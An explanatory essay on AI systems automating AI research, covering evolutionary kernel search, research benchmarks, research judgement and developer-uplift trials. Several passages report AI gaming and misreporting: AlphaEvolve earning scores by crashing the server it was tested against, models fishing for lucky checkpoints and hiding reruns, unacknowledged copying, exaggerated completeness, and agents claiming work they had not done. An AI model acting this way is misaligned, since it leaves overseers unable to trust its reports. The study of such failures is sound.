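Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) announced a system that takes advantage of all this. It improves programs by a process modeled on natural selection, in which a language model supplies the variations and an automatic scorer decides which ones survive. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the loop, which has five steps:

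1. An engineer writes instructions and supplies a starting program and an evaluator, which is a program that scores candidates.
2. AlphaEvolve picks earlier programs from its database and puts them into a prompt.
3. Language models propose changes. In the 2025 version, the fast Gemini Flash supplied many ideas and the stronger Gemini Pro supplied more considered ones.
4. The system compiles and runs each new program, and the evaluator scores it.
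5. The best correct programs go into the database, and the loop returns to step 2.

If the database kept only the programs with the highest scores, it would soon fill up with near-copies of one solution. One remedy is to keep several separate populations, called islands. Another, MAP-Elites, keeps the best program of each type, such as the best short one and the best long one. A slower program with an unusual design can then survive long enough to lead to something better.

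AlphaEvolve's best-known result for AI research was speeding up a kernel used to train Gemini. The kernel multiplies large matrices in pieces, which must be small enough to fit into the chip's fastest memory but large enough to avoid wasting time on moving data. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide the work, which made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. It also sped up an implementation of FlashAttention, a widely used method for computing attention efficiently, by up to 32.5%. A scheduling rule it found for Google's data centers recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing resources. Google DeepMind also reported that kernel work that had taken experts weeks now took days of automated experiments.

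A year after the May 2025 results, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool for designing the company's next AI chips. The system had found better rules for managing cache memory in two days, a job that had taken people months. The payments company Klarna had used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. In July, Google made it available to all its cloud customers (Beyer 2026, *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*).

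### A successor that runs its own search

In AlphaEvolve, the language model proposes programs, and fixed software decides what the model is given and when to test. *AVO* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026), one of AlphaEvolve's strongest successors, comes from the chip company NVIDIA and gives those decisions to an agent. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.6, could read chip manuals, study earlier versions of its work, run tests, diagnose failures and make revisions before submitting anything. When it got stuck, a second mechanism suggested new directions.

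The team had the agent work on attention kernels for NVIDIA's B200 chip. This was a hard target because experts had spent months tuning the two best alternatives, NVIDIA's cuDNN library and FlashAttention-4. Any kernel that gave wrong answers scored zero, however fast it was. The agent worked for seven days without human help and explored more than 500 ideas. It kept 40 versions, fewer than one for every twelve ideas, but the failed attempts took only machine time.

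The final kernel beat FlashAttention-4 by up to 10.5%. It beat cuDNN by 0.4% to 3.5% on causal attention, in which each token attends only to earlier ones. On shorter texts without that restriction, the differences were within measurement noise. The agent had FlashAttention-4's source code, so it was improving on the experts' work rather than replacing it.

Chen and colleagues also compared AVO with three older evolutionary systems given the same amount of time, and AVO did about 31% better than the best of the three. This suggests that the agent's freedom to test and revise meaningfully improved its results.

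Speedups are much larger when the original code is less optimized. On a newer type of attention called GatedDeltaNet, AVO's kernels ran up to 4.1 times as fast as an existing library's. *KernelEvolve* (2025), which describes a system that Meta uses in production, reports speedups of 1.2 to 17 times over baselines in PyTorch, a standard programming library for AI. Speedups depend on how much room for improvement the old code had as well as on the skill of whoever improved it, so these results don't show that Meta's system is better than NVIDIA's. The most important kernels at a frontier company usually have the least room for improvement.

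### From one kernel to a whole training run

DeepMind's Alexander Novikov told VentureBeat that the 23% gain on Gemini's kernel translated into a 1% saving end to end. The gap between the two figures comes from the kernel's share of the work. If an operation takes up a share *f* of the running time and becomes *s* times as fast, the total time falls by

*f* × (1 − 1/*s*).

For the Gemini kernel, *s* was 1.23, so its running time fell by about 19%. This saved 1% of total training time. The kernel must therefore have taken up roughly 5% of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved only about 5%.

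By the same calculation, if attention takes up 20% of a training run and AVO's best gain over cuDNN, 3.5%, holds throughout, the run would be about 0.7% shorter. The real figure could be smaller because the AVO tests measured only the forward pass, in which the model processes its input. Training also needs a backward pass to calculate how to adjust the model.

A 1% saving is still worth having, because on a 90-day run it frees the entire cluster for almost a day. Small savings can also add up. If engineers made every operation in the run 23% faster, the whole run would be 23% faster. Twenty successive savings of 1% would cut the time by about 18%, and 69 would halve it.

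Getting to 69 is difficult because the savings need to come from different parts of the run, and each part gets harder to improve as it approaches the limits of the chip. Some gains also disappear when the chip has to wait for data from another machine, or when the company changes the model's design. Automated search suits this work because it can go through hundreds of minor kernels that no expert would have time for. But I expect the savings to come in small, steady amounts, which are unlikely to make research several times faster on their own.

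The effect on researchers may matter more than the chip time saved. Researchers often have to compare a new model design running on slow code with an old one running on carefully tuned kernels, which is unfair to the new design. AVO needed only about 30 minutes to adapt its attention kernel to grouped-query attention, a variant that uses less memory. If an agent can supply a decent kernel that quickly, a team can test designs it would otherwise have dropped.

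### What the research-engineering benchmarks measure

Benchmarks of research engineering test whether such skills extend beyond kernels. METR's RE-Bench, from November 2024, compares AI agents with 61 human experts on seven open-ended tasks, such as speeding up a kernel or repairing a damaged model. With two hours for each task, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. But the experts made better use of extra time, scoring slightly higher than the agents with eight hours and about twice as high with 32.

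OpenAI's PaperBench, released in April 2025, tests whether agents can reproduce 20 machine learning papers from scratch. It grades their work on 8,316 separate requirements. The best agent in the original tests averaged 21%.

Many automated tests of this kind can no longer distinguish the best models. Recent Claude models beat the highest human baselines on many of Anthropic's tests, and Anthropic didn't run the tests on Mythos 5.1. The clearest series of results comes from Anthropic's task of speeding up the training of a small model. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the starting code four times as fast. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Mythos 5 then made it 69.61 times as fast, according to Data Science Dojo.

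That is superhuman performance, but it doesn't mean Anthropic can train its next model 70 times faster. The starting code clearly had a lot of room for improvement, while experts have spent years working on the code behind a frontier run.

Newer tests use more realistic problems. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra describes a test using 41 real bugs from the company's research experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78.05%, equivalent to 32 of the 41. In Anthropic's CoBench, a model receives the company's code, logs and internal messages from a past moment and must find the root cause of a fault that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored below that.

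Tests built from past faults include only faults that somebody eventually understood. They wouldn't include a bug that went unnoticed, spoiled an experiment and led the team to abandon a good idea.

The scoring rules also limit what a test can show. In PostTrainBench Lite, another test in OpenAI's suite, an agent has five hours and one chip to improve a small model that has had no post-training. It gets full marks for matching the developers' own post-trained version. An agent that found a much better method would get the same marks, so the test can't detect the inventions that would speed up research most. OpenAI also has a test of small-scale pre-training, but acknowledges that success on it doesn't show that an agent can design and operate a frontier run.

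Chan and colleagues note that most benchmarks focus on software engineering and few cover the choice of research ideas. METR suspects that feedback in much real research is scarcer and takes more resources to get than in the tests. A researcher often has to predict which experiment will be informative, or invent a way to measure progress, before there is any score to improve.

### When the score misleads

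Even in engineering, code can pass every test and still be hard to understand or change. The problem appears months later, when someone wants to add a feature and finds the same logic copied into nine places. According to Anthropic's account in The Decoder, Claude's code was somewhat worse than its engineers' code in late 2025 and roughly equal by mid-2026. So this problem has shrunk, but checking still misses a lot. The Decoder also reports that an automatic review by Claude of the code for Anthropic's chatbot site would have found only about a third of the bugs that led to earlier incidents.

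Misleading reports from an agent make more work for its supervisor, who has to read the code if the summary can't be trusted. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 often exaggerated how complete its work was and stated guesses as facts, even when the guesses were easy to check.

Gaming is a different problem, in which the search raises the score without doing the task. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) gives an example from safety research at Google. In early runs on one task, AlphaEvolve sometimes earned high scores by crashing the server it was being tested against, because the evaluator counted a missing response as a success. A search that makes thousands of attempts is much more likely to find such a flaw than a person doing the task honestly, so a score that is reliable enough for people may not be for an automated search.

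The same project used AlphaEvolve to design probes, which are small programs that read a model's internal activity to detect misuse. The evolved designs improved less on new test data than they had during the search. Building a good evaluator, step 1 of the loop, also took a lot of work and may take up most of the human time in a project.

Other tasks have results that are easy to check but have little effect on research. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, where the best earlier method, based on an algorithm from 1969, needed 49. Anyone can verify the result exactly, and mathematicians had looked for an improvement for decades. But the saving in Gemini's training came from a much less glamorous discovery, a better way to divide large matrix multiplications into smaller pieces.

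### A rule for judging a narrow skill

The kernel formula also works for people's time, once it includes the cost of checking. If a task takes up a share *f* of the work, AI makes it *s* times as fast, and checking the results adds *c* (as a share of the original total), the net saving is

*f* × (1 − 1/*s*) − *c*.

Here are some invented figures for a research team:

| Task | Share of the work | Task speedup | Added checking | Net saving |
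|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing research code | 50% | 10 times | 10% | 35% |
| Finding bugs | 10% | 4 times | 1% | 6.5% |
| Plotting charts | 1% | 100 times | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Writing serving code | 10% | 5 times | 9% | −1% |

The hundredfold speedup on charts saves less time than the fourfold one because hardly anyone spends much time on charts. The fivefold speedup on serving code makes the team slower, since people spend more time checking the code than they save by not writing it. For research code, going from a tenfold to a hundredfold speedup would save another 4.5 percentage points, while halving the time spent checking would save five. Once a skill is fast, better checking may therefore save more time than further speedups.

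The share should refer to whatever is in short supply, which is chip time for a kernel and usually people's time for debugging. The checking effort should include building the scorer, spread over all the times the team will use it. Even then, the formula covers only work the team was already doing. It leaves out the value of testing a new model design that someone tries only because an agent can write its kernel in half an hour, and that value depends on whether the design was a good idea.

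## Research judgement and whether it requires general intelligence

Deciding which designs are good ideas takes research judgement, which Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* lists among the areas where people still have an advantage. Research judgement involves several decisions, and it takes longer to tell whether some of them were right than others. The table uses the earlier example of a filter for near-copies of web pages.

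| Decision | In the filter project | When the answer arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a problem | Is better data worth a month of work? | Months later, if ever |
| Proposing an idea | Near-copies might be wasting computing power | After the first few experiments |
| Picking the next experiment | Loosen the filter, or try a larger model? | Hours or days |
| Reading an ambiguous result | Is a tiny improvement real or luck? | After several repeats |
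| Deciding what to scale | Should the filter go into the main training run? | Weeks later, and only roughly |

The last answer is rough because a company that uses the filter in its main run will not train a second frontier model without it for comparison.

### Reinventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of whether models could invent a training method without help. Each model got 3,000 hours of GPU time, a strong existing post-training method, and instructions to find a better one, but no internet access. Epoch AI then compared the result with a recent human invention that neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen.

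The human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), comes from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). Ordinary reinforcement learning on checkable tasks gives a model one number for each attempt. If a 200-line program fails, the number doesn't show which line was wrong. But the computer usually produces an error message too. SDPO gives the model its attempt again along with that message, and trains it toward the choices it would have made if it had seen the message first. In effect, the model is its own teacher and gets a signal about each step.

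On a generous assessment, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared scores at similar training times and counted only gains within the task's scope, the figure fell to 15%, and even that gain seems to have come from copying methods Sol already knew. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models also made their results look better than they were. When their ideas failed, they repeated almost identical training runs, which gave them more chances to get a good score by luck. If chance variation in scores has a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will look about 1.5 points better than it really is. Fable 5's write-up barely mentioned its reruns, which it had described as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and Sol's left them out, so somebody at Epoch AI had to check everything.

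Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training but still didn't fully match it. Astra scored highest, using a partial copy of SDPO that it didn't acknowledge. Fable 5.1 started to build SDPO and gave up after several negative experiments. Either its code was wrong or it read too much into a few bad results. A lack of ideas can't explain the failure, since SDPO was known to work.

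The comparison is harsh on the models in one respect, because SDPO is a published success and most of what human researchers try never becomes one. A capable team with the same instructions and 3,000 hours might have found nothing either. The test shows that these models couldn't produce a good invention on demand. Epoch AI would have to give typical researchers the same task to learn whether the models are worse than they are.

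### Two unpublished questions

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on questions that had no score to improve, unlike the tasks Epoch AI gave its agents. The researchers gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked people who had written those papers to grade the results as conference reviewers. One question was how the personas that language models take on are structured and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when the tables of data given to a model no longer resemble the data it is suited to. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of API credit and additional credit for GPUs.

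The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The engineering was fine. The agents repaired broken GPU environments and ran hundreds of experiments, and the only technical fault they couldn't overcome was a bug in the software that ran them. Nine of eleven collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck in a loop of errors.

The agents' first ideas weren't bad either. Both reviewers noticed that the agents' hypotheses resembled the ones the reviewers had started with. But the agents abandoned them after weak tests on small datasets that the agents had picked by hand or made up. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried a few signals, none of which worked, and concluded that no such signal would, which its reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called "a huge leap".

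The agents could also send drafts to AI reviewers. Their own reviewing agent did not recommend acceptance in any round of revision, and it raised many of the problems that the human experts later did. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again, even though they finished with more than half of their API credit unspent.

The sample was only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. But nearly all the same failures appeared when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software. Kapoor and Narayanan report in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that some coauthors attribute the failures to a lack of creativity, while others think the agents failed to reconsider their early conclusions. The second problem would be much easier to fix, for instance with software that makes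 the agent start over every two days.

### A project in which agents designed every experiment

Anthropic's own project, on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, had a very different result. Performance was measured between a floor, the weak supervisor's performance alone, and a ceiling, the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers recovered 23% of the gap in about a week. A group of Claude agents recovered 97%, using 800 hours of work in total and about $18,000 of computing power. If the floor were 60% accuracy and the ceiling 80%, the researchers would have reached 64.6% and the agents 79.4%.

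The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with each other. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule, so the agents made the three middle decisions in the table. The last decision would probably have gone against them, because the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The comparison with the researchers is uneven, because two people working for a week put in perhaps 80 hours and the agents had about ten times as long. Nobody knows how the researchers would have done with 800 hours.

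The score may explain part of the difference between this project and the rejected papers. The supervision agents learned after each experiment whether they were getting closer, while the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer. But a clear score isn't enough, since Epoch AI's agents had one and failed. The room for improvement probably matters as well. A week of work by two people leaves plenty for a large search to find, whereas Epoch AI's agents had to improve on a strong method and match the best result of a whole research project.

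Agents can also fail when people set the research direction. For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked scientists, mostly from US national laboratories, for 15 directions that would extend their own papers and the conditions a good follow-up would have to meet. Most of the scientists' papers were in natural science. Nine agents each wrote a follow-up for every direction, knowing all the conditions in advance. None of the 135 follow-ups met every condition, which is a strict standard, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they claimed work the agent had not done or gave numbers that contradicted the evidence. GPT-6 Astra did best on integrity, passing 11 times out of 15, but the automatic grader also ran on Astra.

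### Which decisions AI can make today

Proposing ideas seems to be the smallest obstacle, as long as the ideas don't have to be fundamentally new. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* reports on 153 runs in which 18 models tried to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The starting code took 3,290 steps, and the human record was 2,600. The agents had no internet access. Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps, closing 82% of the gap to the human record, while Opus 5 closed 54% and GPT-5.6 Sol 36%. Fable 5's run was the longest, but it and Opus 5 also led when Prime Intellect compared all the models at equal budgets.

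Almost every model found the same winning ideas, all of which resembled published ones. The models differed in how they picked experiments and interpreted the results. Weaker models dropped an idea after one unlucky run, or counted a crash caused by their own code as evidence against it. Grok 4.5 twice lost a useful technique because of its own bugs. Stronger models reran tests with borderline results and retested rejected ideas after changing the rest of the recipe, since a change that did nothing before might now help. When single changes stopped helping, Fable 5 tried pairs of changes that hurt separately but helped together.

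Choosing the next step well is a good part of what researchers mean by taste, and the best models now show this skill on small, fast experiments. To look for it in ordinary work, Anthropic collected 129 moments from early 2026 when one of its researchers was about to take a detour. It showed a model the session up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whose choice was better. Opus 4.5 beat the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview, five months later, did so 64% of the time.

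The researcher had chosen badly at those moments. At another 127, where the researcher's move was already strong, the models made the better choice only about 20% of the time. A model that always overruled the researcher would therefore do well only if bad choices were common. It would make the better choice 42% of the time if the researcher chose badly at half of the moments, and about 24% of the time if the researcher chose badly at one in ten. Nobody knows in advance which choices are bad, so the model is more useful for offering a second opinion that the researcher can ignore.

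There is much less evidence about choosing problems. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on Epoch AI's everyday tasks, including planning research projects and graphic design, and the best two averaged 65%. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a later test in which Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra also missed the standard for employees. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) describes 25 machine learning challenges in which agents must devise their own experiments and measures of success. All five models tested fell below the target. None of these tests measures problem choice on its own, but the results give little reason to leave it to models.

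Decisions about scaling have hardly been studied, partly because so few organizations make them. In the closest case, GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained Luna, a smaller OpenAI model, from what The Decoder calls a fairly underspecified prompt. OpenAI says this saved researchers several weeks. It shows that an agent can take a real model through a training phase, but not that it can decide whether an unproven method deserves a large share of the company's chips.

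### The argument that judgement is general intelligence

Some people doubt that any of this will add up to good judgement before AI is generally intelligent. Their argument has three premises:

1. Research can't get much faster without good judgement, because fast engineering is wasted on bad ideas.
2. Good judgement is a single ability that draws on everything a person knows and can do.
3. Nobody can train it as a narrow skill, because frontier problems are always new and feedback on them comes late.

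If all three are true, only a system with general intelligence can supply the judgement, and a large speedup has to wait for one.

#### Whether fast research needs better judgement from AI

The first premise is true, but people can supply the judgement. Anthropic argues that if setting the direction is less than 10% of the work and Claude does the rest, each of its researchers can direct far more work than before, even if Claude never develops judgement of its own.

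Whether research judgement requires general intelligence depends on the kind of research. Vladimir Nesov distinguishes routine research, which adjusts and extends approaches that people already understand, from frontier research, where nobody yet knows what sort of approach will work. Anthropic argues that most progress is routine work in which developers scale something up, see what breaks and fix it, and that ideas as important as the Transformer (the network design behind today's language models) come years apart. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* likewise assumes that a great deal of AI research is essentially software engineering.

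Kapoor and Narayanan expect agents to make quick progress on efficiency, where results are easy to verify, but they don't think this will lead to explosive progress in all areas. The speedrun is a small example of their concern. The agents started with code that already used Muon, a training algorithm that people invented in 2024, and made their gains by tuning and extending the recipe around it. A company that automated only this kind of work might improve quickly for a while and then have to wait for someone to invent a comparable algorithm. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research.

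#### Whether judgement is one ability

The agents in these tests were good at some of the five decisions but not others, which suggests that judgement isn't a single ability. They proposed hypotheses that experts found sensible, then abandoned them for poor reasons. They recognized the flaws in their own papers but couldn't fix them. In the speedrun, models with nearly the same ideas differed greatly in how well they tested them.

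General intelligence doesn't guarantee good judgement in people. A brilliant chemist who moves into AI may pick poor experiments for the first year, and much of what they lack is experience of which small results tend to hold up at scale. That sounds more like a narrow skill. Even experienced people are unreliable. Kirgis and colleagues mention that when NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, so an AI system wouldn't need perfect judgement to be as useful as a second committee.

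Choosing a problem is the part of research judgement that most plausibly requires general intelligence. A good choice may depend on what customers want, what competitors are likely to do, which chips arrive next year and whether the one person who understands the old code is about to leave. A system would probably need to be fairly general to handle all of that.

Fable 5 and Opus 5, which tested ideas best in the speedrun, are also strong at most other things, so their judgement may have improved because the models became more general. The tests that suggest judgement has separate parts can't rule this out. To find out, someone would have to train a model on research decisions alone and see whether its decisions improved while its other abilities stayed the same.

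#### Whether anyone can train it

Paleka addresses the third premise in *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025). Measuring which ideas are good is hard because outcomes are sparse and come long after the idea. Paleka still expects companies to train models on the whole path from idea to code to experiment to result.

Large AI companies could train a model in research judgement using their own records, which contain a great many experiments, including unpublished failures. The model could read each proposal and predict the outcome, and a program could immediately score the prediction against the recorded result. This would need no skill outside AI research. However, the records leave out ideas that researchers dismissed without testing, and they contain very few frontier training runs. A model trained on them might also learn past researchers' habits and reject the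 unusual ideas that matter most.

Anthropic speculates that AI may fail at research taste for a while and then learn it, as it did with explaining jokes. The comparison is encouraging but loose, because the internet is full of jokes and people's reactions to them but contains hardly any decisions about frontier training runs.

Running many quick trials can replace some judgement. Suppose one in ten of a good researcher's ideas works, but only one in a hundred of an AI system's. The system can find as many good ideas as the researcher by testing ten times as many. But the tests are noisy. If a test passes 80% of the good ideas and 5% of the bad ones, then 1,000 of the system's ideas will produce 8 real improvements and about 50 false ones, so only 14% of the apparent successes are real. Testing those 58 ideas a second time adds little work and raises the share to about 72%.

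Repeating tests, which set the stronger models apart in the speedrun, can make up for much poor research judgement. It doesn't help when the system never thinks of an idea, or when a gain disappears in larger models. Repeating tests also uses compute that better judgement would save.

Public records suggest that quick, easy trials haven't yet transformed even the fields that suit them. METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) tracked seven measures of progress in optimization, including the strength of a chess program and the time needed to train small models. By August, none showed a clear acceleration, although AI had contributed to two of them. METR finds this somewhat puzzling. AI companies may be keeping their best discoveries to themselves, and people have spent far more on using AI to find security flaws, where discoveries did accelerate sharply.

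### The Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics is a harder case for the argument. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Alpöge found the proof with Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Lean's community certified it the next day.

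Solving a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for more than 160 years presumably took deep new ideas. But three days before the proof, Epoch AI had reported that Fable 5.2, Anthropic's newest public model, fell short of its employee standard on ordinary work. The model that produced the proof may be considerably stronger than Fable 5.2, but it would be strange to conclude that it must be generally intelligent because it is extraordinary at mathematics. A simpler explanation is that its abilities are uneven, with mathematics far ahead of the rest.

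Much of the judgement in the table was unnecessary here. The problem was already famous, Lean checked whether each step was valid, and there was nothing to scale up. But Lean can't check whether a valid step helps complete the proof. Choosing which intermediate results to aim for still takes judgement, and a bad choice can produce thousands of correct but useless lines. This is very similar to picking the next experiment, and Claude must have done a lot of it well.

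In remarks that Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Alpöge describes guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". It is unclear how much the proof depended on that guidance. A staff member who isn't a mathematician prompted an earlier Anthropic result on the hypothesis by asking Claude to attempt the problem and leaving the mathematical choices to it. METR, which quotes that account, cautions that a simple prompt can hide the expertise that went into choosing the problem, training the model and verifying the answer.

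The proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis makes it hard to argue that deep ideas require general intelligence, but it is weaker evidence about AI research, where checking is slower and less certain. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) confirms both the original proof and a 76,000-line version that appeared five days later. The original was therefore more than 200 times longer than necessary. That did no harm in Lean, but no one would approve a training project that used 200 times as many experiments as it needed.

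### Handing over projects or shortening the loop

Most of these tests give an agent a whole project and evaluate the result. Paleka thinks this is the wrong way to judge how much AI speeds up research. People and AI can do more together by shortening the time between having an idea and finding out whether it works. An agent can turn rough instructions into code, run the experiment, fix small faults, check for suspicious results and alert the researcher when something goes wrong, while the researcher makes the decisions that need taste. These tasks take up a lot of researchers' time, and companies can get training examples by recording how their own staff do them.

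The personas project shows the risk of handing an agent a whole project. The agent settled on its method after five hours and had 139 hours left, including an extension. If one of the original authors had spent ten minutes reading its notes then, they could have told it that its data was too narrow and sent it back to the other methods. Instead, they discovered the problem when the paper was finished. The same review would have helped little in a project with a reliable score, which is one reason Anthropic's supervision agents could work alone for so long.

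Collaboration is also limited by the time the agent spends waiting for the person. If an experiment takes six hours and the researcher needs an hour to review the result and reply, she accounts for a seventh of the total time. If AI cuts the experiment to half an hour, she accounts for two thirds. She then has good reason to let the agent choose the next experiment whenever a wrong choice would waste less time than waiting for her, even if her own choice would usually be better.

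## Trials and surveys of how much faster people work with AI

Uplift studies compare what people get done with AI agents to what they would have done without them. Nobody can observe both for the same person and the same task, since a second attempt is always easier. A randomized trial therefore randomly assigns which tasks people do with AI, so that the two sets of tasks are alike on average. A survey asks people to imagine how much they would have done without AI.

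### Time, output and value

Even in a perfect comparison, the measured speedup depends on what is counted. METR uses the example of an engineer who divides her time equally between documents and code changes. A document takes an hour with or without AI, but AI cuts the time for a code change from five hours to one. Her output in a 40-hour week therefore rises from 20 documents and 4 code changes to 20 of each.

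| What the study counts | Calculation | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Time saved on the old week's tasks | 40 hours ÷ 24 hours | 1.67 times |
| Value of the week's work | √(20 × 20) ÷ √(20 × 4) | 2.24 times |
| Time saved on the new week's tasks | 120 hours ÷ 40 hours | 3 times |
| Number of code changes | 20 ÷ 4 | 5 times |

The formula for value is only an illustration. It assumes that many code changes are worth little without documents to accompany them. But METR shows that the gain in value lies between the two time measures whenever people know where AI helps them and divide their time accordingly. Value is also the closest of the four measures to researcher uplift.

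The measures differ more when people take on work that nobody would have done without AI, which METR calls "Cadillac tasks". In a report on a survey of technical workers, METR (2026) imagines someone who spends a tenth of the week making a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If the rest of the week's work goes at the usual speed, the average speed for the week is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30, or 3.9 times normal. But the person has gained only a website and lost half a day of other work. If the website is worth less than that work, AI has made the week slightly less productive.

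Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, and they estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened otherwise. Some of this work was probably worth doing, since staff mentioned extra tests, documentation and small repairs to awkward code, which can save time later. They also mentioned dashboards that were nice to have.

### The trial in which AI slowed people down

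*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports the best-known randomized trial, which dates from early 2025. In the trial, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 real tasks, mostly bug fixes and new features, which took two hours on average. The tasks came from large open-source projects with strict quality standards and an average of more than a million lines of code. The typical participant had contributed to the same project for five years.

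Each developer described a task and forecast how long it would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether the developer could use AI for it. Because the task was described before the flip, nobody could save the easy tasks for AI or count extra code as extra progress. Most developers used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, together with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They could ignore the AI when they thought it wouldn't help.

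Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. The confidence interval, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well, ran from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had saved them 20%. Outside experts' forecasts were even further off, with economists predicting a cut of 39% and machine learning experts a cut of 38%.

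The developers thought they worked 1.25 times as fast with AI as without it, but they actually worked about 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Their forecasts distinguished long tasks from short ones fairly well, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times, but they misjudged how much difference AI made.

Screen recordings help explain the slowdown. With AI, developers spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to the code they accepted. The developers had also built up unwritten knowledge of their projects over years, which the AI lacked. Some developers found that working with AI took less effort, which might be why it felt faster, but Becker and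 colleagues found no clear evidence about how the reduced effort affected their speed.

Developers also wrote 47% more lines of code per hour that the work was forecast to take when they could use AI. A study that measured productivity in lines of code would therefore have found a large gain, even though the tasks took longer.

The slowdown result is out of date, because today's agents are far stronger than the tools tested. Even with those tools, Becker and colleagues thought AI might well speed up people on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. The more lasting finding is that skilled people can use a tool for months and still be wrong about whether it saves them time.

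### Why the follow-up could not settle the question

METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new recruits took 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect.

METR thinks these figures are probably a lower bound, largely because developers had come to rely on AI. More of them refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without it. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it easier to refuse. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% withheld some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said they avoided submitting tasks that would take AI two hours and a person 20 hours.

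A single withheld task of that kind can change the result a lot. Suppose a developer also has nine ordinary tasks that take two hours each by hand and 10% less with AI. AI cuts her total time for all ten from 38 hours to 18.2, a saving of 52%. If she withholds the big task, even a perfectly run trial will find a saving of only 10%. METR's method compares the logarithms of the times, so a long task counts no more than a short one. By this measure, the saving is about 28% with the big task and 10% without it.

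The blogger TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, used METR's data to estimate how much this might matter. The speedup was 6% overall, 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 25% for the developer who gained most. TFD then assumed that half the tasks and half the developers were missing and that they resembled the best cases in the data, which gave a speedup of about 20%. TFD chose assumptions that lean toward a high figure, but the estimate could still be too low if the missing tasks include some unlike those submitted, such as a task that AI shortens from 20 hours to two. However, METR points out that only a minority of developers and tasks seem to be missing, which limits the error.

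#### Timing people who run several agents

Another problem was that some developers no longer knew how long a task had taken them, because they would give it to an agent and work on something else until the agent finished. Suppose a task would take a developer two hours by hand, and an agent also needs two hours, during which she spends ten minutes writing instructions and checking the result. AI has saved no time if we count the full two hours, but has made her twelve times as fast if we count only her ten minutes. The twelvefold figure is closer to the truth if she used the other 110 minutes well, but AI saved no time if she needed the result before she could do anything else.

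METR (2026) estimated speedups for seven of its technical staff from records of 5,305 coding-agent sessions in January 2026. A language model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful work, and METR compared this with the time each person had spent actively directing agents. The estimated task speedups ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. The person with the highest speedup ran more than two main agents at once on average, while the others mostly ran one.

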